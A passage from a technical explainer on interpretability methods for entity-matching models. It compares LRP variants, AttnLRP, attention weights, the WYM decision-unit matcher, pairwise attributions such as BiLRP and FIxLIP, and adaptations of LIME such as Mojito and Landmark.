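$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5. The stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large one absorbs nearly all of it. On pair A, using $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the two ReLU neurons lowers the scores to 0.16 and 0.48.

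**The positive-contributions rule** avoids the cancelling altogether by ignoring negative contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, including the bias if it is positive. The brand neuron has two positive contributions of 1, so each "sony" gets half of 0.2. However, this rule discards evidence against the prediction. If "prize" adds 0.4 to a spam score and "invoice" subtracts 0.1, the basic rule gives them 0.4 and −0.1, while the positive-contributions rule gives them 0.3 and 0.

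The positive-contributions rule is a special case, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, of a rule that weights positive and negative contributions by two factors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that sum to 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, each "sony" again scores 0.2. Practitioners also mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for instance, applies the epsilon rule to the final layer and the $\alpha\beta$ rule to the layers below it.

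### DeepLIFT, and six answers for one pair

DeepLIFT also passes scores back through the network, but compares every neuron with its value at a baseline input. For an activation function, it uses the change in output divided by the change in input, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as a "discrete gradient". From an empty pair to pair A, the brand neuron's sum rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half and each "sony" gets 0.1. Because DeepLIFT measures the whole change from the baseline, it can also give nonzero scores in the spam filter's flat region, where "prize" and "winner" get 0.2 each. Basic LRP gives both words zero there, because the neuron is off and the whole 0.4 goes to the output's bias.

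| Method | Each brand word | Each code word | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| LRP, epsilon rule ($\varepsilon = 0.25$) | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| LRP, positive contributions | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

All six give the code three times the score of the brand, but the sizes of their scores differ. As with occlusion and SHAP, the right size depends on whether the scores are meant to predict the effect of a deletion or to divide up the total, and examining the network can't decide between those aims.

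None of these methods explains pair B, the non-match. Bach and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.5 from a probability, so that negative outputs mean "no". Pair B's output is then −0.4, but because all the agreement neurons are inactive, the whole −0.4 is assigned to the output's bias and every word scores zero.

The scores can also depend on details of the network that don't affect its output for any real pair of records. For example, if we replace $b_1 + b_2 - 1$ with $2b_1 + b_2 - 2$, the brand neuron still outputs 1 when both copies of "sony" are present and 0 otherwise, so the matcher gives every pair the same score as before. But integrated gradients now gives the left-hand "sony" 0.13 and the right-hand one 0.07. The two networks differ only at in-between inputs such as $b_1 = b_2 = 0.6$, which correspond to no text but lie on the path that integrated gradients uses. A method that only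 deletes whole words gives both networks the same scores.

### Transformers need rules of their own

Ditto and all the large language models are transformers, which contain operations that the basic LRP rule doesn't fit. In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each word. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to measure how relevant they are to each other, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for that word is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Since Ditto reads both records as one string, attention lets the left-hand "sony" affect what the network computes for the right-hand one.

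*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation layers as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this ignores how the weights came about, and derive a rule for each operation:

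- **Products.** The basic rule assumes a fixed weight and a variable input, but in attention both factors depend on the text. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. If the toy matcher checked the brand by multiplying $b_1$ by $b_2$, each "sony" would get 0.1. Treating one factor as a constant, as CP-LRP does, would give one copy 0.2 and the other nothing.
- **Softmax.** With $N$ inputs that are all zero, softmax still returns $1/N$ for each, as if it had a bias. AttnLRP lets this hidden bias absorb part of the relevance. An input $x_i$ gets $x_i\,(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j)$, where $s_i$ is the softmax output for that input and the $R$ values are the relevances arriving from above.
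- **Normalisation.** These layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling every number in it changes nothing. Shares computed from the gradient then add up to almost zero, and a bias term absorbs about 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP does, and passes the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by removing parts of the input in order of relevance. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. The area between the two output curves measures this difference, and a larger area is better.

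| Method | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Vision transformer, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Kernel SHAP | not run | not run | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with gamma rule | not run | not run | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

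Gradient times input did little better than chance on the language model, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients in deep networks. On photos, most of the improvement came from applying the gamma rule to the ordinary linear layers. This rule boosts positive contributions without discarding negative ones, and it raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP used the same rule, and its treatment of attention added only 0.13.

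They also checked whether the top-scoring word piece lay inside the marked answer to a reading-comprehension question. For Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each word piece to a few specialised sub-networks, the top-scoring piece was inside the answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%. This tests plausibility, since the marked answer is where a person would look.

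### Which rules are best is still open

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw in the rule for products. The scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and the rule halves the relevance at each step. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper confirms this on two small attention networks that compute the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

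They also compared the methods with occlusion on BERT, an early transformer language model. On short film-review sentences, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full-length reviews, the two LRP methods scored 0.26 and 0.25. You and colleagues attribute the gap on short sentences to the softmax rule, mainly in the middle and later layers. But occlusion is a questionable standard where words act jointly, as pair A shows. On tests that remove words in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the full reviews. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP clearly ahead on film reviews with LLaMa 2, so the ranking seems to depend on the model.

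AttnLRP also assigns no relevance to a word's position, although transformers receive position as a separate input. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for it. On LLaMa 2-7b, this reduced the error in one perturbation test by 14.5%, and relevance from positions alone did about as well as AttnLRP. AttnLRP stayed slightly ahead in one of twelve comparisons on film-review models. Position could matter a great deal for a matcher because it helps show which record a word belongs to. However, the new method adds up only positive relevance at the end, so its scores can't show evidence against a match.

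In more recent work, researchers still choose rules case by case. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP and an earlier method that combines relevance with attention gradients conserve relevance only in transformers where every position attends to every other. On other designs, both methods either halt at a layer they have no rule for or stop conserving relevance without warning. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tries several combinations of rules on each architecture and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness test.

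### Are attention weights an explanation?

Achtibat and colleagues argue against reading attention weights as an explanation, although the weights are available after every prediction and seem to show which words the model used. The weights cover only part of the model, and much of its factual knowledge sits in other layers. They are also the same whichever output one wants to explain. A matcher might put a large weight between two model codes because they agree or because they differ, and the weight is positive in both cases.

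Another objection is that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. An attention layer that puts all its weight on the second word outputs 2, and so does one that puts half on the first and half on the third. Naim and Asher (2024), who defend attention in *On explaining with attention matrices*, accept that this happens whenever the text is long enough relative to the size of the value vectors. If the weights could have been quite different without changing the prediction, it is hard to say that they caused it.

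They respond by removing the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the layer's output, and call what is left efficient attention. In their experiments, different weights that led to the same prediction had the same efficient attention, and swapping in a different efficient attention changed the prediction. They also argue that attention must have a causal role, because a transformer without it would do much worse on any task that needs context.

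This restores uniqueness, but it can make the explanation less informative. In the example with three words, both sets of weights become one third for each word, even though the first layer took its output entirely from the second word. Efficient attention can also be negative, despite a proof by Naim and Asher that it never is, so it can't always be read as a set of proportions. With the same three values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The causal argument is sound, but it shows only that attention matters to the output, and a relevance score must also indicate how much each word matters and in which direction.

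### Few passes, but only with the weights

Gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass. LRP takes about the same amount of computation, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a close variant of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient. For 10,000 candidate pairs, either method needs 10,000 backward passes. Integrated gradients with 100 points would need a million, and Kernel SHAP would need ten million model calls. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their language-model tests because of the computation it requires.

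Only someone who can run the model and read its internal values can make this saving. A company can use any of these methods if it matches records with an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, but none if it sends the records to a commercial model through an API.

LRP also takes more programming than the other methods, because every kind of layer needs a rule. AttnLRP's software library contains a separately adapted copy of each supported model, including BERT, GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures. On reading comprehension, the top-scoring word piece was part of the answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large, a relative of the models behind Ditto. But for additions, they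 suggest splitting relevance among the terms according to their absolute size, which Bach and colleagues had warned would hide evidence against a prediction.

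## How can two matched words be scored as one unit?

Scoring the two copies of "sony" as one unit and the two copies of "dsc100" as another avoids double-counting in pair A. Removing both copies of "sony" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and removing both copies of "dsc100" instead lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3. The losses, 0.2 and 0.6, add up to the 0.8 that an explanation has to divide.

The choice of method also no longer affects the scores. Two units allow only four copies of the pair, which score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and a linear surrogate can reproduce all four values. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME at any kernel width therefore all give the two units scores of 0.2 and 0.6.

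This works neatly because the toy matcher adds up its two agreements. Suppose a matcher returned 0.9 when the brand and the code both agree, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either pair of words would then lower the score by 0.8, and the two drops would again add up to twice the total drop. Scoring matched words together also doesn't help with pair B, since no removal changes its score. In real records, the method also needs a way to decide which words belong together, which is easy for two copies of "sony" but harder for "srvr" and "svr".

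*An Intrinsically Interpretable Entity Matching System* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues, 2023) presents WYM ("Why do You Match?"), a matcher that divides two records into decision units before it makes a prediction. A decision unit is either a pair of similar words, one from each record, or a single word with no counterpart. Baraldi and colleagues argue that scores for individual words are confusing in this task because many words appear in both matching records, and the two copies of a word can get different scores.

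### Forming the pairs

WYM drops very common words and gives each remaining word an embedding from BERT. The best-performing version uses Sentence-BERT, a variant trained to compare sentences. These embeddings depend on context, so the vector for "sony" also carries some information about the rest of its record.

WYM compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then pairs words with an adapted algorithm for the stable-marriage problem. In that problem, the members of two groups rank each other, and the aim is a pairing in which no two people prefer each other to their partners. WYM ranks each word's possible partners by similarity. Because the similarity between two words is the same in both directions, repeatedly pairing the two most similar remaining words produces a stable pairing.

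The algorithm runs three times:

1. It pairs words within the same field, such as the two titles, if their similarity is at least 0.6.
2. It pairs leftover words across fields, with a threshold of 0.65. This catches values that someone entered in the wrong field.
3. It compares the words that are still left over with words that already have a partner, with a threshold of 0.7. One word can therefore belong to several pairs, which helps when a record repeats or paraphrases something.

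The threshold rises because two words in the same field probably describe the same property, while later passes search more widely, with less evidence that two words belong together. Any word left unpaired becomes its own unit.

One of the paper's examples is a pair of matching records for a Microsoft software licence. The first is titled "exch srvr external sa eng 39400416" and costs 42,166, and the second is titled "39400416 exch svr external l/sa" and costs 22,575. WYM pairs the two copies of "exch", the two product codes and the two prices, among others, and leaves "eng" unpaired.

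### Scoring each unit

A pair of identical words can be strong or weak evidence of a match. Two records that share a product code usually describe the same product, but two records that share a brand often don't. WYM therefore uses a small neural network to give each unit a relevance score between −1 (evidence against a match) and 1 (evidence for a match).

The training data has labels only for whole pairs of records, so Baraldi and colleagues construct a target for each unit with a rule:

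| | Similar pair of words | Dissimilar pair, or a word on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The records match | 1 | 0 |
| The records don't match | 0 | −1 |

A preset threshold separates similar from dissimilar, and it can differ between the two rows. WYM then averages each unit's targets over all its occurrences. For identical words, this average is the share of matches among the training examples that contain the pair. If "sony" is paired with "sony" in 100 training examples, of which 10 are matches, the unit's target is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0) / 100 = 0.1. A code that two records share only when they match gets a target of 1.

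In the table, a shared word in non-matching records counts as 0. If it counted as −1, the target for "sony" would be −0.8, and the network would learn that a shared brand is evidence against a match. This would happen with many words, because most examples in the benchmark datasets are non-matches.

The network's input is the mean of the two embeddings and the absolute difference between them, so the order of the records doesn't affect the score. For an unmatched word, a vector of zeros replaces the missing embedding. Because the input is built from embeddings rather than the words themselves, the network can also score words that never occurred in training, such as a new product's code.

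### From relevance to impact

A relevance score describes one unit in isolation and does not yet measure its contribution to the decision. Records have different numbers of units, but a classifier needs fixed-length input, so WYM summarises the relevance scores by their maximum, minimum, count, sum, mean, median and range. It computes these statistics for each field, for each record and for the two records together. A final classifier uses them to predict "match" or "non-match".

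WYM then uses the classifier's coefficients to calculate how much each unit contributes. Suppose the mean relevance in the title field has a coefficient of 4, and the title has two units with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so this feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the classifier's sum. Taking the mean divides each score by 2, so each unit's share is 4/2 times its relevance, which gives 1.8 and 0.2. A unit's impact score combines its shares from all the features it affects.

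In *Interpretable Entity Matching with WYM* (2023), a shorter paper on the system, Baraldi and colleagues follow two records of a song called "x2cu" through these steps. The pair of titles has a relevance of 0.822 and an impact of 3.246, so the classifier multiplied its score by almost 4. The word "clean", which only one record has in its album title, has a relevance of −0.149 and an impact of −0.236, so its score was multiplied by about 1.6.

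The final classifier in this paper is a logistic regression, and the impact scores add up to its prediction:

$$P(\text{match}) = \text{sigmoid}\Bigl(b + \sum_{u} \text{impact}_u\Bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the regression's intercept, and the sigmoid is a function that turns any number into a probability. This is a form of completeness with the intercept as the baseline. The scores are added before the sigmoid is applied, so they are not in units of probability. An impact of 3.246 multiplies the odds of a match by about 26.

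Impact and relevance can have opposite signs. In the licence example, the pair of prices has positive relevance but negative impact. Baraldi and colleagues explain that the two prices are related terms when considered alone, but that price matters for deciding whether two products are the same.

The arithmetic doesn't quite support that explanation. In a linear classifier, a positive relevance score becomes a negative impact only if the combined coefficient is negative. The same coefficient would also make two identical prices count against a match if their relevance was positive. Overlap between the features may be a better explanation. If a field has only one unit, its mean, median, sum, maximum and minimum are all the same number, and when features overlap this much, the signs of individual coefficients are often hard to interpret.

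The paper's other example, a non-match between a Sony camera and a Nikon camera case, has a similar oddity. The word "sony" has no partner in the second record, yet its impact supports a match. Baraldi and colleagues suspect the dataset causes this, because the brand is often missing from one of the records.

### Accuracy

On 12 of the DeepMatcher datasets, WYM reached an average F1 of 0.852 in 2023, compared with 0.927 for Ditto and 0.830 for an improved DeepMatcher. WYM scored about the same as Ditto on easy datasets such as DBLP-ACM, where both reached 0.99. It scored about 0.25 lower on Abt-Buy (0.645 against 0.893) and on the dirty version of Walmart-Amazon (0.603 against 0.857).

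Many of WYM's errors come from product codes. BERT splits unfamiliar strings into fragments, and two different codes can have embeddings similar enough to form a pair. The codes of the two Belkin cases differ only in the last digit, so pairing them could turn the clearest difference between the products into evidence for a match. When Baraldi and colleagues added a rule that only identical codes may form a pair, the F1 on Abt-Buy rose from 0.645 to 0.754.

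They also replaced parts of WYM with simpler ones to see how much each part contributes:

| Version of WYM | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.85 |
| Cosine similarity as the relevance score | 0.82 |
| Relevance of 1 for every pair and 0 for every single word | 0.77 |
| Pairing by spelling instead of embeddings | 0.79 |
| Pairing by spelling, with relevance of 1 or 0 | 0.63 |
| Six summary statistics instead of the full set | 0.79 |

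WYM reaches 0.77 using only whether each word has a partner, so the pairs contain much of the information. The learned relevance scores raise this by 8 points, only 3 more than plain cosine similarity does.

WYM can explain about 20 record pairs per second. Ditto classifies about 130 per second without explaining them. At that rate, a single LIME explanation of Ditto would take 38 seconds, because LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of the pair by default.

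### Short explanations that users prefer

Fewer units make explanations shorter, and most of WYM's impact comes from a few of them. The top 3% of units typically account for 18 to 40% of the total impact, depending on the dataset, and the top 20% account for 50 to 83%. This makes the explanations easier to read, although a short explanation can still be wrong.

Baraldi and colleagues also showed three pairs of records to 15 colleagues and doctoral students, with one explanation from WYM and another that LIME computed for Ditto. The participants usually preferred WYM's decision units. When the two records were identical, they were also satisfied with LIME's word scores. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.787, where 1 means complete agreement.

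This is weak evidence that decision units are better. The participants came from the developers' own university, and there were only three examples. The explanations also differed in both their units and the matchers they described, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. Most importantly, a preference for an explanation is evidence that it is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the matcher.

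### How much of WYM is transparent?

The main argument for WYM is that its explanation is part of its decision procedure. This is true of the last step if the final classifier is a logistic regression, because anyone can add up the impact scores to recover the prediction. But the original system trains ten types of classifier on each dataset and keeps the one with the best F1. One of the ten is nearest neighbours, which classifies an example from the most similar training examples and has no coefficients. Others are collections of decision trees, which can rank features by importance but don't give each one a signed coefficient.

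In the main results, the best classifier on five of the 12 datasets has no coefficients to map back to the units. It was nearest neighbours on Amazon-Google and a tree-based method on Walmart-Amazon, the beer and restaurant datasets, and the dirty version of iTunes-Amazon.

The original paper calls all ten classifiers interpretable and says that WYM extracts "the coefficients learned" from them, but it doesn't explain what WYM does with classifiers that have no coefficients. Baraldi's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Textual Applications* (2025), repeats this description. The shorter paper names only logistic regression, but its results table still reports the average of 0.852 from the pool of ten. Logistic regression alone averaged 0.831, about the same as DeepMatcher, and this is the fairer figure for a version of WYM whose impact scores add up exactly to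 its prediction.

Even 0.852 may be slightly too high for the pool. WYM's reported F1 is the best of the ten on every dataset, which would be very unlikely if Baraldi and colleagues had chosen the classifiers on separate validation data.

The two papers also have a smaller inconsistency in their impact scores. The original paper averages a unit's shares from different features, but the exact total in the shorter paper requires adding them.

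The earlier steps are harder to inspect. An impact score of 3.246 for "x2cu" shows how much the pair counted in the final sum, but not why its relevance was 0.822. A neural network with three hidden layers produced that relevance score from the output of an even larger network. The training targets don't explain the score either, because they come from a rule that Baraldi and colleagues devised, and the network only approximates them. And because the embeddings depend on context, the score for "sony" paired with "sony" may partly reflect other words in the two records.

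Readers can see how WYM combines its evidence, but not how it weighs each piece. Using cosine similarity as the relevance score would remove one of the two networks and lower F1 by 3 points. Readers could then at least check that a high score means the two embeddings are similar.

### Pair scores for existing similarity models

Many models compare two texts without pairing their words. A dual encoder turns each text into one vector and returns the dot product or cosine similarity of the two vectors. If it uses the same network for both texts, it is called a Siamese encoder. Search engines use dual encoders because this lets them compute the vectors for all documents in advance.

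One way to score pairs of words is to expand the dot product. Suppose that "sony" has a vector of length $\sqrt{0.2}$ and "dsc100" has a vector of length $\sqrt{0.6}$, at right angles to each other, and that a record's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. The dot product for pair A is then 0.8, which is the toy matcher's score without the constant 0.1. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of words: 0.2 for the two copies of "sony", 0.6 for the two copies of "dsc100", and 0 for each pairing of "sony" with "dsc100".

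Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from this observation. If the encoder is a linear map with columns $W_i$, the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is exactly

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,\,i'} \langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle \, x_i \, x'_{i'}$$

so every pair of features has its own term. A real encoder isn't linear. One simple extension multiplies the two inputs by the second derivative of the similarity, which measures how much the effect of one word depends on the other. This is the counterpart of gradient times input for pairs, and it suffers from the same noisy gradients in deep networks.

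Eberle and colleagues therefore developed BiLRP, which applies layer-wise relevance propagation to both encoders. For each number $m$ in the left-hand embedding, LRP computes how much each left-hand word $i$ contributed to it ($R_{im}$). It does the same for each right-hand word $i'$ ($R'_{i'm}$). The score of a pair is

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im}\, R'_{i'm}$$

where $h$ is the length of the embedding. If the left-hand "sony" contributed 0.4 to one of these numbers and the right-hand "sony" contributed 0.5, that number adds 0.2 to the pair's score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) displays the result as a graph, with weighted lines from the features of one input to the features of the other.

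The pair scores add up to the similarity if the network has no bias terms. BiLRP needs $2h$ backward passes for an embedding of $h$ numbers, or 1,536 when $h = 768$. But the passes for one record don't depend on the other record, so a program can store their results and reuse them for every pair that includes it.

### Do the pair scores find the right pairs?

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most neural networks, so Eberle and colleagues made a task where it is known. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two sequences of six digits. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, so the correct explanation is the pairs of matching digits. BiLRP's scores came closest to this explanation, while the method based on second derivatives added spurious negative scores.

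In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) ran a similar test with text. They fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns two sentences share, then compared three kinds of pair scores with the true pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, BiLRP scored 0.81, word embedding similarity 0.67, and the second-derivative method 0.62.

This result matters for WYM, which also pairs words by embedding similarity. In this test, embedding similarity mainly linked words to their own copies, whether or not they were nouns, but the model was using only some of those words.

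*MaxSimE* (Brito and Iser, 2023) explains search results using only embedding similarity, by linking each word of the query to the most similar word in the document. The idea comes from ColBERT, a search model that computes its score from these best matches, so for ColBERT the links are part of the calculation. For other models, Brito and Iser say only that the explanations are faithful "under certain conditions". The method could go wrong with the noun-counting model, for example, because it would also link shared verbs, which that model had learned to ignore.

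BiLRP has also uncovered unintended matches. Part of the similarity between two video frames of a football corner kick came from the corner flag. When Eberle and colleagues compared scanned astronomical tables, a general image network based part of the similarity on the tables' borders, whereas a network designed for the task matched the digits.

### Integrated gradients for two inputs

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs. Their starting point is the part of the score that requires both texts. With $a$ and $b$ as the texts and $r$ as a baseline, it is

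$$f(a,b) - f(a,r) - f(r,b) + f(r,r)$$

For pair A, with an empty record as the baseline, this is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. The method divides this 0.8 among the word pairs. For each encoder, it averages the derivatives of the embedding along a straight line from the baseline to the text, then multiplies the two sets of averages. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that BiLRP has the same form, except that its factors come from propagation rules.

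For the pair scores to add up to the model's output, the baseline must have a similarity of zero to every text. To achieve this, Möller and colleagues shifted all the embeddings, replaced cosine similarity with a dot product, and fine-tuned the model again. The best adjusted model's correlation with human similarity judgements was 85.9, compared with 87.6 for a standard model. The explanation therefore describes a slightly different model from the one the user started with.

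The result casts doubt on short explanations. The top 5% of word pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, which by that measure is even more concise than WYM. But the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so the pairs' total was often far from the actual score. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when an explanation included at least 78% of all pairs.

Möller and colleagues call their scores provably correct because they add up to the prediction. But as with ordinary integrated gradients, how the prediction is divided among the scores depends on the integration path. The scores usually apply to a late layer of the network because scores for earlier layers take many more steps to calculate. In the best model, 50 steps were enough for the ninth of 12 layers, but 2,500 were too few for the earliest ones. By the ninth layer, the vector at the position of "sony"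 also contains information from neighbouring words.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, applied the method to CLIP, a dual encoder that compares images with captions. They left the model unchanged, so the pair scores add up only approximately to its output. For an object named in the caption, the highest-scoring part of the image lay inside the object's outline in 79% of cases. A version of LIME for pairs reached only 35%, but it was about as good as their method at finding important words in the caption.

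When an image contained two objects that the caption also named, CLIP's pair score between one object's name and the other object was negative in 66% of cases. Explaining a non-match such as pair B requires this kind of evidence, which deletion doesn't provide. A dual encoder trained to match products could place "sony" and "nikon" in partly opposite directions, which would give the pair a negative score. But CLIP often gave positive scores to different objects that tend to occur together, such as those in a kitchen, and brands in the same product category might also get positive scores.

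### Pair scores from masked copies

BiLRP and the integrated-gradient method both rely on the two encoders being separate, so neither applies directly to Ditto, which reads both records together. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, instead fit a surrogate to masked copies of the input, as LIME does, but include a term for every pair:

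$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The method, called FIxLIP, keeps each word and image region visible with probability $p$, and $M$ is the set of those that remain. A higher $p$ produces copies closer to the original. On pair A, the surrogate would reproduce the toy matcher exactly for any $p$. The constant would be 0.1, the term for the two copies of "sony" would be 0.2, the term for the two codes would be 0.6, and every other term would be zero.

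The pair scores can also be converted into scores for single words. Each word's score is its own term plus $p$ times the sum of the terms for the pairs it belongs to. At $p = 0.5$, each "sony" gets 0.1, which is its Shapley value. As $p$ approaches 1, each word's score approaches 0.2, its occlusion score. The pair's own score is 0.2 in both cases.

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on images made by combining four photos, with a caption that named all four objects. They measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the right photo, where random scores get 0.25. Methods that score words and image regions one at a time got 0.28 to 0.37, and FIxLIP got 0.81 to 0.86. The integrated-gradient method for CLIP got 0.92, but it was poor at predicting which sets of words and regions would keep the similarity high. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it scores only pairs that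 link the caption to the image, and leaves out single words and pairs within the caption. An explanation of a matcher could have the same problem if it scored only pairs across the two records.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP's pair scores to BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images and text.

The main drawback is that the surrogate has to estimate a score for every pair of words, and two records of 20 words each have 780 pairs. With a dual encoder, FIxLIP can combine every masked image with every masked text, so 1,500 masked copies of each yield over two million similarity scores, but Ditto would need a separate run for every combination.

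Scoring only pairs of similar words, as WYM does, would take much less computation, but findings in Baraldi's dissertation suggest that it may not suit a matcher like Ditto. In BERT models fine-tuned for entity matching, attention between words with similar meanings fell in the last layers, and the gradients for such pairs had little to do with how similar the words were. Attention weights are weak evidence, and the dissertation measured similarity with an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Still, if these matchers rely on combinations of dissimilar words, an explanation restricted to similar pairs would miss those combinations.

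## Why do LIME and SHAP struggle with pairs of records, and what has been done about it?

LIME and SHAP struggle with pairs of records because a matcher compares the two records, while these methods usually only remove words. Removing a word can break an agreement between the records but can't create one, so it reveals little about why two records failed to match.

Barlaug names three problems: the effect of a word depends on the other record, removing words can't explain most non-matches, and pairs differ in how many words have to change before the score changes. Several methods built for entity matching address these problems by changing which copies of the pair LIME tests, while others replace LIME.

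### Three problems

A linear surrogate has no term for an agreement between a word in one record and a word in the other, as pair A showed. Removing words from both records at once also wastes many of the altered copies. In *Using Landmarks for Explaining Entity Matching Models* (2021), Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues point out that LIME sometimes removes the same word from both records, and that most of the altered copies become non-matches. Of the 16 possible copies of pair A, 12 score below 0.5, because the toy matcher needs "dsc100" in both records to declare a match.

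**Non-matches.** In pair B ("sony dsc100" and "nikon d5"), no deletion moves the score from 0.1, so LIME and SHAP give every word zero. But copying "dsc100" into the right-hand record gives the two records a shared model code, which raises the score to 0.7 and flips the decision to "match". Copying "sony" instead raises the score only to 0.3. The code is therefore the more important difference, but deleting words alone cannot show this.

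Real matchers can be slightly more responsive to removals. Barlaug gives the example of two phones, one of which is a blue "pro" model. Removing "Pro" from its record may raise the score, because the other record doesn't contain that word. Removing "Blue" may change nothing, because the other record has no colour to compare it with. Most removals have little effect when the matcher is confident that two records differ, which matters because most candidate pairs are non-matches.

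A single word decides the outcome for some pairs, but in others, such as many in the iTunes-Amazon dataset, the song, artist and album all agree, and the matcher's prediction stays confident when any one word is removed. Scoring whole fields would give larger effects, but it wouldn't show which word in a long product title decided the outcome. The best unit size varies between matchers, and even between pairs in the same dataset.

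### Mojito copies whole fields

Di Cicco, Firmani and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to adapt LIME to this task in *Interpreting deep learning models for entity resolution*. Their tool, Mojito, has a "drop" mode, which removes words as ordinary LIME does, and a "copy" mode, which replaces the value of a field in one record with the value of the same field in the other. Copying can turn a non-match into a match.

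If the records in pair B have separate fields for the brand and the code, copying the brand raises the score by 0.2 and copying the code raises it by 0.6, so the copy mode finds the right explanation. But if each record has only a title, Mojito has to replace all of "nikon d5" with "sony dsc100". The score rises by 0.8, which Mojito divides equally among the words of the field. This gives "sony" and "dsc100" 0.4 each, although the code matters three times as much to this matcher.

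Barlaug also objects that the copy mode works only if every field in one record has a counterpart in the other, and that users have to learn to read two kinds of explanation, because a drop-mode score measures the effect of losing a word and a copy-mode score measures the effect of gaining a field.

### Landmark changes one record at a time

Baraldi and colleagues, whose group later built WYM, developed Landmark Explanation to keep the scores at the word level. It holds one record fixed, as the "landmark", and lets LIME remove words only from the other. It then swaps the records and repeats the process, so each pair gets two explanations.

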